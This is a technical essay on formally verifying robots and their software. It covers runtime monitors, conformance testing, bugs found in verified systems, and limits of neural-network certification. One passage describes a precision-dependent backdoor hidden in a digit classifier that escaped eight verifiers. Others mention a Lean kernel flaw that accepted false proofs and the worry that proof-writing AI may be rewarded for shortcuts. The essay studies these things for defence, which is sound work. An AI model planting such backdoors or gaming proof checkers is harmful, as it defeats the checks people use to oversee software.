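These theorems don't guarantee that a robot will behave correctly. The tank controller with the mistyped sign ends normally and doesn't misuse memory, so a theorem of this kind would be true of it, but the tank would still overflow. For a robot, the theorems are mainly useful for supporting other proofs. *VeriPhy* has to assume that the robot's unproved software can't overwrite the guard's memory, and a proof that this software never misuses memory would be good evidence for that assumption.

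Other AI-written proofs cover more of what a program is meant to do. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further with the software behind the Signal messenger. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved, among other things, forward secrecy, which means roughly that somebody who steals your keys today still can't read the messages you sent last month. The theorems are about Signal's unmodified machine code. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

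Like the argument about robots, this one combines a property of the design with a proof that the machine code inherits it. If AI can write such a proof for Signal, it can probably write one for a robot's guard, which is much smaller. The rest of the robot's software is harder to verify. Antithesis points out that both the Anthropic and the Google DeepMind proofs cover only single-threaded code, while a robot usually runs programs for its camera, its route and its motors at the same time. Unlike the theorems about Signal, those about a robot also need assumptions about how it moves, such as how it brakes.

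Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Both work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with this work, but the tank example supports their point. An AI could soon prove, perhaps in minutes, that a controller's machine code never sets an inflow above (M − x)/ε, but somebody would still have to know that this is the limit to prove.

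## Whether the robot and its surroundings fit the model

Platzer pointed out that renaming a file containing a proof about a bouncing ball to car.kyx does not make any car safer. Putting a better model in the file helps only if somebody shows that the model fits the car. Platzer's method is to compare the model with measurements of the real machine while it runs.

### A wet floor

At 2 m/s, the robot with the quick controller may accelerate if the obstacle is at least 2.46 metres away. If the obstacle approaches at its top speed of 1 m/s, but the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s² instead of 2, the robot needs 4.61 metres. Its program still uses 2.46.

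| Time | Distance to the obstacle | Robot's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.46 m | 2.0 m/s | The rule allows full throttle, and the robot accelerates |
| 0.1 s | 2.15 m | 2.1 m/s | The robot starts to brake as hard as it can |
| 0.2 s | 1.85 m | 2.0 m/s | On a dry floor, it would already be down to 1.9 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 0 m | 1.3 m/s | They collide |

The robot followed its rule at every decision, its software has no bug, and the theorem is true. If the obstacle had stood still, the robot would have stopped about 5 centimetres short of it, so a test with a cardboard box would not have exposed the problem.

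A manufacturer who expects wet floors can enter a lower braking strength in the formula, because Mitsch and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for brakes of uncertain strength. With 2.46 metres of room, the robot would then have to keep to about 1.2 m/s, on dry floors as well as wet ones. But the manufacturer has to know what to allow for. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways real robots differ from simulated ones, and many of them would affect this robot. Friction varies from one patch of floor to the next, debris gets under the wheels, and parts wear out. Motors lose torque when the battery's voltage drops. The drop depends on the load, the temperature and the battery's age, and simulators rarely include any of this.

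### How ModelPlex checks the fit

*ModelPlex*, the method behind *VeriPhy*'s guard, produces a runtime monitor from a proved model. The monitor compares two successive sets of readings and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. For the water tank, the derivation goes like this:

1. Take one round of the model's loop, in which the controller picks a flow f and the water then moves for up to ε seconds.
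2. Write down the claim that *some* run of this round leads from the old readings to the new ones. In symbols, this is ⟨*decide* ; *wait*⟩(x = x⁺, f = f⁺, t = t⁺), where the plus sign marks a new reading.
3. Use the theorem prover to turn this claim into plain arithmetic. The differential equation disappears, because its solution is x + f·t. What remains is −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (M − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, with no level below zero.
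4. While the tank is in use, put the readings into this formula in every cycle.

The first three steps can take as long as necessary because they happen in advance. The last step takes only a few multiplications and comparisons.

Suppose the 10-litre tank holds 8 litres and the controller orders half a litre a second. Two seconds later the gauge should show 9 litres. If it shows 9.4, no run of the model produces that reading, and the monitor raises an alarm. Perhaps the valve lets through more than it should, or somebody is adding water with a hose. If the gauge shows 9, the safety proof applies. The tank was in a safe state at the last reading, and every run of the model leads from safe states to safe states, so the tank is still safe. The same reasoning applies in the next cycle. The monitor therefore keeps checking the traceability assumption, which the 2014 paper made without checking.

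Part of the formula, −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (M − x)/ε, concerns only the controller's decision. A *controller monitor* checks this part before the valve moves and can replace a forbidden flow with a safe one. A *model monitor* checks the whole formula, including how the water moved, so it can run only after the next reading. When either check fails, the machine switches to a *fallback*, a simple action such as closing the valve or braking.

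Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* why monitoring the safety property itself works for ordinary software but not for cars. A program that is about to break a rule can stop and report an error. But if a car's monitor checks only that other cars are at least a foot away, it raises the alarm too late to prevent a crash. A monitor derived from the proof checks that the car has enough room to stop, so it can reject a bad decision early.

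### The ball that loses speed

The bouncing ball shows what happens when the model is wrong. Its model has two parts, as the tank's does. In the air, the ball moves under gravity. On the ground, a "controller", which here is just the physics of bouncing, reverses its velocity. Platzer's model includes a factor c, the share of its speed that the ball keeps when it bounces, but the proof assumes that c is 1, so the ball loses no speed.

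The controller monitor therefore requires a ball that lands at 5 m/s to leave the ground at 5 m/s. If a real ball leaves at 4 m/s, the check fails.

The model monitor covers the fall as well. Its main condition is

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

where x is the height, v is the speed, and g is 9.81 m/s². To land at 5 m/s, the ball has to start from rest at a height of 1.27 metres. Just after the bounce its height is 0, so the left side is −25. If it leaves at 5 m/s, the right side is −25 as well. If it leaves at 4 m/s, the right side is −16, and the monitor reports that the ball does not fit the model. The real ball has lost 36% of its energy.

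No theorem prover could have found this mistake, because the proof is correct for c = 1. It took one measurement.

This departure from the model is harmless, though. The safety property was that the ball never rises above its starting height, and a ball that leaves at 4 m/s rises only to 0.82 metres. The monitor still raises the alarm because it checks whether the ball fits the model, not whether the difference affects safety. A more permissive model, in which the ball may keep any share of its speed up to 100%, fixes this. The safety property is still provable, since a ball that never gains energy can't rise higher than it started, and the new monitor accepts 4 m/s. If somebody hits the ball and it leaves at 6 m/s, the new monitor correctly rejects this, because the ball will rise to 1.83 metres, above its starting height.

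A model of a robot that assumes one exact braking strength produces many false alarms. Allowing a range of braking strengths reduces them but requires longer safe distances.

### Alarms that come too late, or never

On the wet floor, a model monitor raises an alarm at 0.2 seconds in the table. The controller ordered braking at 2 m/s², so the speed should have dropped from 2.1 to 1.9 m/s, but it is 2.0 m/s. No monitor that takes readings every 0.1 seconds could have detected this sooner. The alarm doesn't prevent a collision, because the fallback is to brake as hard as possible and the robot is already doing that. It would need about 4 metres to avoid the obstacle on this floor, but it has only 1.85.

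Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about fallbacks. Under the first, the robot remains safe if the fallback replaces a forbidden decision before it takes effect. The second covers motion that departs from the model. In that case, the robot remains safe if the fallback takes over at the last reading that still fitted the model and the motion follows the model from then on. But the alarm comes one reading later, and as Mitsch and Platzer note, there is "no way of reverting time". On the wet floor, the motion doesn't follow the model afterwards either.

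The monitor is much more useful if it detects a departure from the model before the robot has to stop for someone. If the robot had braked on the wet floor a minute earlier, with nobody around, the same alarm would have come in time to stop it or switch it to the rule for weak brakes. An engineer could therefore make the robot test its brakes regularly. Mitsch and colleagues include a check that no obstacle moves faster than V, which would detect a cyclist at 7 m/s. But the robot can stop in time only if its sensors detect the cyclist from about 9 metres away, roughly the distance that a correct value of V would have required.

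The fallback also has to be safe. Stopping is usually safe for an indoor robot, but an aircraft can't stop. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, the pilot can instead avoid another aircraft by flying in a circle. The proof that the circle is safe assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, so it no longer applies if the alarm goes off because the other aircraft has started to turn.

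A monitor also depends on its sensors, although it can sometimes detect a faulty one. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck while petrol kept flowing into the tank. A model monitor that received inflow data would have rejected the readings, because the level should have been rising. A gauge that always reads one litre too low is harder to detect. The level and the reading rise by the same amount, so every pair of readings fits the model until the tank is full. The reading then stops rising when, according to the model, it should still be rising, but by that time the tank is already overflowing.

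### Uncertain measurements

Real gauges are never exact. If the tank should contain 9 litres and the gauge shows 9.01, the monitor described so far raises an alarm. The 2018 paper extends *ModelPlex* to sensors and actuators with errors of limited size.

For actuators, the new monitor checks whether any permitted error could explain the readings. For example, if the model allows the brakes to deliver between half and all of the ordered 2 m/s², the monitor accepts a drop in speed of 0.1 to 0.2 m/s over 0.1 seconds. Readings from the wet floor would pass this check, which is correct because the robot would also be using the longer safe distance.

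The monitor accepts two successive sensor readings if the model allows a change from some true value close enough to the first reading to some true value close enough to the second. The controller, however, has to choose only actions that are safe for *every* true value that the reading allows.

A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a gradual change. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, another aircraft flies at a constant speed of 0.5, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. Two readings of a constant speed can then differ by at most 0.2, so the monitor checks only that each reading is within 0.2 of the previous one. If the sensor shows 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.8, each step passes, and the readings could keep rising indefinitely without failing the check.

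The solution is for the monitor to track which true values are still possible. The first reading, 0.5, leaves everything from 0.4 to 0.6. The second allows 0.55 to 0.75, so together they leave 0.55 to 0.6. The third allows 0.7 to 0.9, which does not overlap that range, so the monitor raises the alarm. It needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the whole history.

The extra precision requires more computation. The monitor for the ground robot contains 275 arithmetical and logical operations if its brakes are uncertain, and almost 11,000 if its sensors are, which is still little work for a modern processor. Mitsch and Platzer also simulated several of their other examples. The monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect, but when they were uncertain, 94% of the steps that the water tank's monitor accepted were free of violations. These simulations were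 generated from the models, so they test whether the monitor detects departures from the model, but not how often a real tank departs from it.

All of this assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds the stated limit. Mitsch and Platzer expect other software to find faulty sensors and discard outliers by comparing several sources. The small robot in *VeriPhy*'s corridor test failed to detect about 6% of obstacles, so it would have needed such software.

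The limit on obstacles' speed, V, can be uncertain too. The ground-robot paper suggests taking it from statistics, for instance by setting it two standard deviations above the average, so the guarantee depends on how good those statistics are. If speeds are normally distributed, about 2.3% of obstacles are faster than V. A delivery robot that meets a thousand people in a day would then meet about 23 who move faster than the proof assumes.

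### Fitting the model to recorded motion

On the fast course in the driving simulator, *VeriPhy*'s check on motion failed about two thirds of the time. *Conformance testing* compares a model with recorded runs of the real machine, so a manufacturer could discover such a poor fit before selling the car.

*Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of conformance testing designed for safety proofs. It uses the model's *reachable set*, which contains every state the model could be in at a given moment. The model passes if every measurement lies inside the reachable set for the time of that measurement.

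Suppose engineers record three runs of the robot braking from 2 m/s, and after half a second its speeds are 0.98, 1.05 and 1.10 m/s. A model with a braking power of exactly 2 m/s² allows only 1.00 m/s, so it fits none of the runs. If the engineers let the braking power vary between 1.8 and 2.04 m/s², the model allows any speed from 0.98 to 1.10 m/s and fits all three. They must then calculate the safe distance from the weakest braking, which increases it from 2.46 to 2.70 metres.

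Showing that the robot is safe doesn't require a stricter test, in which the model must reproduce each recorded run from beginning to end. If no state the model can reach is a collision, and the robot is always in one of those states, then the robot doesn't collide, even if it moves between them in a way the model doesn't allow. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys the many other ways to define a match, so a claim that a model "conforms" means little without the definition used.

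As in trace validation, a model that allows every behaviour always passes, so engineers look for the tightest model that still contains the data. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) treats this as an optimisation problem for robots that touch things. A program searches for the physical parameters and error ranges that give the smallest reachable sets that still enclose all the measurements.

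Researchers have also done this for a real automated car. They used recordings of its driving to work out how much unpredictability the model needed. A model with perfectly predictable motion would hardly have included the recorded behaviour. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes similar tests for automated driving and for a wind turbine. Others have fitted models to the movements of human arms and of pedestrians. A robot's manufacturer would need this kind of evidence to choose V.

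In theory, a model's safety carries over to the real machine if the model's reachable set contains everything the machine could do. But *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can compute everything a real machine could do, so engineers can check conformance only for a finite number of measurements and can't prove it in general. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, likewise claims only that the results carry over to all *previous* observations. If every recorded run took place on a dry floor, the range from 1.8 to 2.04 m/s² passes the check, but the robot can still collide on a wet floor.

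Conformance testing and runtime monitors therefore complement each other. Tests show how much variation the model must allow to keep false alarms rare in ordinary use. The monitor checks the robot against the model on untested floors, with the delay described above.

Engineers can also use laboratory measurements to build the model. In *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification*, Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues (2021) studied an ABB robot that sprays electrically charged paint. The voltage can reach 90,000 volts in air that may contain flammable solvent, so it has to match the level the operator sets. An earlier version of the software had passed the company's certified tests but sometimes failed to keep the voltage at that level. The researchers modelled the electrical hardware from experiments with real paint robots and combined this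 with a model of the software, so their result covers the actual voltage as well as the software's commands.

### One handover, checked three ways

Conformance tests can show that a model gets a known quantity wrong. They are less likely to show that it leaves out a kind of event, because engineers first have to decide what to measure. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) looked for such omissions by applying several methods to the same requirement and investigating every disagreement between the results.

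Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person. It picks the object up, holds it out, and lets go only when its sensors report that the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. A weaker one, for a research prototype, set the limit at 60%. The team used three methods:

- A model checker calculated the probability of success in a model written by hand.
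- A simulator ran the robot's real code with simulated physics and a simulated person.
- Ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the real robot, after some practice.

The model checker reported a success rate of 100.0%, so the robot appeared to meet both requirements. In the simulator, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the object before the person could take it. Nobody had thought of this when writing the model. With the real robot, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. That result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 80% to 93%, so the robot almost certainly fails the 95% requirement that it had passed in the model.

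The simulator was also wrong, but in the other direction. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of attempts, compared with 2% in the experiments with volunteers, partly because the developers had left placeholder values in the simulator's physics. Most of the real failures had other causes. In 7 of the 98 handovers in which the robot kept its grip, the person pulled too gently for the sensor to detect, and in 3 more the motion-tracking system lost track of the object.

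The team needed several attempts to correct the model. They first replaced their guesses about the sensors with the measured failure rates, but the success rate in the model was still almost 100%. The model let each sensor retry as often as necessary, so one missed reading hardly mattered. Because the measured rates were for whole handovers, not single readings, the team changed the model to give each sensor only one chance. The success rate then fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

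| | Model checker | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100.0% | 80% | 88% |
| After the corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | not repeated |

The close agreement in the second row, near 88%, is unsurprising because the team adjusted both the model and the simulator to the same 100 experiments. A better test would be to predict the success rate in a new situation, such as with a heavier object or with people who had not practised, and then measure it. Webster and colleagues warn that the overall match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is, because its rates for individual kinds of failure are further off.

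The disagreements are the stronger evidence for combining the methods, since each method revealed something the others had missed. The software crash occurred once in 500 simulated handovers, when the robot's motion planner took too long to respond. It never occurred in the 100 real handovers, and the model did not include it. The first result matters most for a proof about a robot, because the model checker worked correctly but still gave the wrong answer about whether the robot was good enough. The model had left out the possibility of dropping things.

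### World models for AI in general

Some AI researchers want to use proofs of this kind for much more powerful systems than delivery robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model is supposed to represent its own uncertainty, so the proof may cover a range of possibilities or put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

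The structure and the main objection are the same as for the robot on its track. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the threats people worry about most. To prove that an AI system will not help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone would need a model that predicts what new biological material does in a human body, and would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use the model.

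Stating the uncertainty helps when people know roughly what they are uncertain about. For example, braking power on an unknown floor is a single number, and engineers can give a lowest plausible value for it. Nobody has a comparable range for the effects of an unfamiliar molecule. A cautious modeller could allow for every effect that can't be ruled out, but then hardly any action would be provably safe, much as a robot that allows for cyclists everywhere can hardly move on a busy pavement.

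Runtime monitors don't help much with Dickson's example either. A pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone noticed that the world model was wrong, and no fallback action would undo the harm. On the wet floor, by contrast, the robot's speed departs from the model within a tenth of a second, though even that is too late if somebody is close by.

Work from 2026 gives each side some support. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify the model gap as closed in an open world, which favours Dickson. Aljalbout and colleagues agree that no simulator is perfect, but they add that controllers developed in simulation can still work on real robots if the controllers can tolerate the differences. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing, which is good evidence that an imperfect model can be useful. But a drone's developers can watch it crash, correct the simulator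 and try again, while Dickson's doubts are about cases in which the first failure could do serious harm.

A world model is therefore easier to defend for a warehouse robot or a power grid than for an AI system that can act anywhere. In a warehouse, few quantities matter, sensors can measure them many times a second, and the operator can keep out things the model doesn't cover.

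## What unverified parts can undo

Even in a warehouse where the model fits well, a robot has many parts that no proof covers. A proved controller gets distances from a camera's object detector, sends commands through a motor driver, and runs when the operating system schedules it. The detector, driver and operating system are *unverified components*, and the controller's proof relies on all of them.

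### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers deal with this by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They give each component a contract of the form "if the assumption holds, the component keeps its guarantee". Then they check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from something they know about the surroundings. For the robot on its track, two of the contracts might be:

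- **Detector:** if the light is good, it reports every obstacle within 5 metres, with an error of at most 10 centimetres.
- **Controller:** if the detector reports every obstacle within 5 metres, with an error of at most 10 centimetres, the robot never hits anything while it is moving.

Together they imply that the robot never hits anything while moving in good light.

Mitsch and colleagues proved a theorem much like the second contract. Nobody has proved the first, because it is about a trained program and what obstacles look like, which no formula describes. Suppose the first contract fails once. The robot is driving at 2 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 3 metres ahead in good light, but the detector classifies the pedestrian as a shadow and reports a free track. The controller is therefore allowed to accelerate, and does so at 1 m/s². After 0.8 seconds the detector recognises the pedestrian.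 By then the robot is 1 metre away and moving at 2.8 m/s, and it needs 2 metres to stop. Even if it brakes instantly, it hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s.

With a working detector, it would have stopped in time, because it had 3 metres and needed only 2.56 at that speed with that error. The controller satisfied its contract throughout. The theorem is also still true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, but the false condition also means that the theorem gives no protection here. A runtime monitor would not have detected a problem either, because the readings were identical to those from a clear track.

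Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose the camera measures the robot's speed accurately only below 3 m/s, and the controller keeps the robot below 3 m/s only if the measurements are accurate. This circular reasoning is sound if each component relies only on what the other has done so far. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to now, both hold at the next step, so together they work like an invariant. The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will *eventually* happen. If two robots at a doorway are each guaranteed to go through once the other has gone, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

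### Sixteen bugs in proved software

If proofs work, most bugs found in partly proved software should be outside the proved part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs in which several computers cooperate to store data or keep identical copies of it. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with damaged and repeated messages, and found 16 bugs.

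| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |
| The specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
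| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The shim-layer bugs are the same kind of broken contract that hurt the pedestrian. Verdi's programmers assumed that the operating system would always deliver a whole request at once, which isn't guaranteed. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one.

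The build-tool bug was more alarming because it could have hidden any other mistake. The tool stopped reading the prover's output before the line reporting a crash, so it accepted every program, including those with false assertions. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. None of the tool faults were in the core that reasons about proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and had never meant the specification to cover this protection. That is fair, but someone who relied on the word "verified" might have discovered the gap only after it caused a failure.

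For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four mature systems without such proofs. The reports included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The bug totals can't be compared, because the proved systems were research prototypes with few users and far fewer features. But the proofs were supposed to prevent protocol bugs, and a long, deliberate search for such bugs in the proved systems found none.

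The faulty connecting components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed to be correct, so they are a good place to concentrate testing. The researchers' tests, aimed only at the unproved parts, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers didn't look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so the study doesn't show that those are safe to ignore. In *VeriPhy*'s robot, the connecting code, or shim layer, consists of six small functions that read the sensors and set the motors. This evidence suggests testing them more than the guard itself.

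### Faults underneath the proof

A 2026 case involves a lower layer. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in the theorem prover Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking AI agent would not learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. The agent then ran the program about 105 million times on damaged and malicious files.

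It found no memory errors in the code of lean-zip, but it did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the part that unpacks archives, which no theorem covered. This part used the file size stated in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory and crash. The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is for the largest number of bytes that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far beyond them. A malicious archive of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this.

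Lean's developers confirmed the fault and fixed it on 14 April 2026, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026). In July they had to repair the kernel itself, the small program that checks proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, though it had another one. Exploiting the flaw took deliberate trickery, so it probably doesn't affect proofs written in good faith. Still, it is a reason to run important proofs through two checkers, particularly now that AI systems write many of them and might be rewarded for finding a shortcut.

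### What people prove about neural networks

The object detector in a modern robot is usually a neural network, so an obvious way to close the gap is to prove properties of the network too. Researchers have built many tools for this, most of which prove *robustness*. This means that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label as that image.

Suppose the network gives a photograph a score of 5.0 for "pedestrian" and its next-highest score, 3.8, for "shadow", a lead of 1.2. One can calculate from the network's weights how fast this lead can change as the image changes. If it changes by at most 3 per unit of distance between images, it shrinks by at most 0.9 within a distance of 0.3. "Pedestrian" is still ahead, so the photograph is certified as robust at that distance.

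This is much less than the controller needs from its detector. The certificate covers only one photograph and images very similar to it, so it may not cover an image of the next pedestrian. It also doesn't show that the label is right. If the network mislabels a pedestrian as a shadow, the calculation may certify that it will make the same mistake on every similar image.

#### Real numbers and rounded ones

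Even this limited result may not apply to the network in the robot. The proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store and is rounded to 2⁵³. The order of the additions in a network depends on the processor and the software, and it may vary from run to run.

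In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built an attack from sums of this kind. They hid the sums in a network that reads handwritten digits and used them as switches. The network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version failed on a graphics processor when given images one at a time, but worked on the same processor when given them in batches of ten.

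They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight detected the easiest backdoor, but none detected the one that depends on the precision of the arithmetic, or the hardest of those that depend on the order of the sums. (That last one did not go off in any environment the team tried, but it might in another.) The verifiers had correctly bounded the output of a network that computes with real numbers, but the network that actually runs rounds its results.

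*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much rounding matters for networks that, unlike the sabotaged ones above, nobody has tampered with. Murray used a certifier that is itself formally verified and does its calculation about the top label's lead in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, he searched for certified test images that the real network would label differently after a change within the standard distance, and found none. Rounding produced false certificates only at distances of around a millionth, which are of no practical interest.

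He then altered the networks by adding a huge number to every neuron in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those approvals were now false. For the worst of the three networks, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

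Rounding is therefore probably a minor risk for a manufacturer who trains the network in-house, but a real one for a manufacturer who downloads the weights from an unknown source. Murray also offers a remedy, a stricter check that allows for rounding. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, it rejected every certificate known to be false, and on most of the networks it approved nearly as many images as before. However, the program that runs the check is unverified Python, so extending the proof has also moved the boundary between the verified and unverified parts. More accurate arithmetic also doesn't help when the network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

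### Testing a table against a theorem

A proof can be useful for a component that is too large to verify, if engineers test the component against the proved model. The best example is ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system for airliners. It instructs pilots to climb, descend, or avoid one of the two. Its designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, then used a computer to score every possible instruction in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the situation in the table, interpolates between the nearest entries, and usually gives the instruction with the best score.

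The table is a product of optimisation, so it contains no simple rule that a theorem prover could examine. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, approached it from the other side:

1. For each instruction, they worked out a *safe region*, the positions and speeds from which following the instruction prevents a near-collision. Aviation engineers define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
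2. They proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera that if a pilot follows only instructions given inside their safe regions, no near-collision occurs.
3. They went through the grid points of the table and checked whether the instruction at each point lay inside its safe region.

Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet a second, and one pilot is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot responds immediately with the acceleration the model assumes, a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to rise 100 feet. The two aircraft close about 5,550 feet in that time and must still be more than 500 feet apart when the climb reaches 100 feet. The instruction is therefore safe only if it is given when they are at least about 6,050 feet, or one nautical mile, apart. If the table first gave it at 5,000 feet, the comparison would flag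 that entry. In the fuller model, the pilot may take up to 5 seconds to react, so the instruction has to come much earlier.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that the result depends mostly on how the safe region is defined. The paper uses two definitions. One quantifies over every future moment, which suits the proof, and the other consists of explicit boundaries, which are quick to check against millions of entries. The team proved in KeYmaera that the two are equivalent. Without that proof, they might have proved one property and tested the table against a different one.

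The comparison identified parts of the table that are provably safe, as well as situations in which following the table could lead to a near-collision. The team reported these situations to the developers of ACAS X. Some may not have been faults, because the first model required each instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an instruction a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved further safe regions for instructions that a later one can still correct. They again found instructions in the real system that conflicted with the theorem.

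This use of a proof doesn't need the traceability assumption, because the team checked the table against the model and found places where the two disagree. The result still depends on the model's assumptions that the aircraft knows both positions and speeds perfectly, that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot obeys. The comparison also leaves out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

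#### A network in place of the table

The table takes up several gigabytes, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it in less space. They then face the problem of proving something about a network again. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that this is a serious obstacle because the tools applied to these networks can't handle continuous motion and accept only regions with straight edges, while the safe regions in this problem are curved.

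*Safety nets* avoid much of the difficulty. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes them, engineers divide all possible situations into boxes, and a verifier checks whether the network can give advice in each box that conflicts with the original table. For boxes that fail, the system stores the table's entries. In flight, it uses those entries if the current situation falls in a stored box and uses the network otherwise. The network's errors then don't affect the advice, however many there are, provided the verifier found them all. But correctness here means agreement with the table, so the system also reproduces any dangerous advice the table contains.

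### Robots that run on foundation models

ACAS X at least has a small, fixed set of instructions. Many newer robots use *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad collections of text and images, to interpret spoken requests and decide how to carry them out. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on such robots, separates three things that can go wrong. Take the request "bring the red book on the table to the sofa":

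- The robot may misunderstand the request and look for a different book.
- Its action may not have the intended effect, for instance because the book slips out of its gripper.
- Its picture of the world may be out of date, so that it goes back to the table for a book it has already moved.

LIMP, one of the dissertation's systems, uses foundation models to translate a request into explicit constraints, such as reaching the sofa while keeping away from a certain area. A planner then looks for a plan that satisfies them. People can inspect the constraints before the robot sets off, which makes the first kind of error visible, and engineers can check the plan against them exactly. But if the model misread the request, the plan will be wrong even if it provably satisfies the constraints.

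Foundation models are also slow, which matters for any proof that assumes a maximum time ε between decisions. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some controllers that generate a whole movement by gradual refinement make only one or two decisions a second on a robot's own hardware. At 1.5 decisions a second, the robot on its track would need a safe distance of 5.33 metres at 2 m/s, instead of 2.46 metres with the quick controller. A faster version of such a controller makes more than 60 decisions a second, which would cut the distance to about 2.1 metres.

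A small proved guard that makes its own decision every 0.1 seconds avoids this problem, because it can brake while the large model is still computing. But the guard needs processor time on schedule. Grover and colleagues describe how these large models move so much data that they compete with the sensors for memory, causing delays that can make a controller miss its deadlines. An unproved program can therefore break the guard's assumptions even if it never sends the guard a wrong message.

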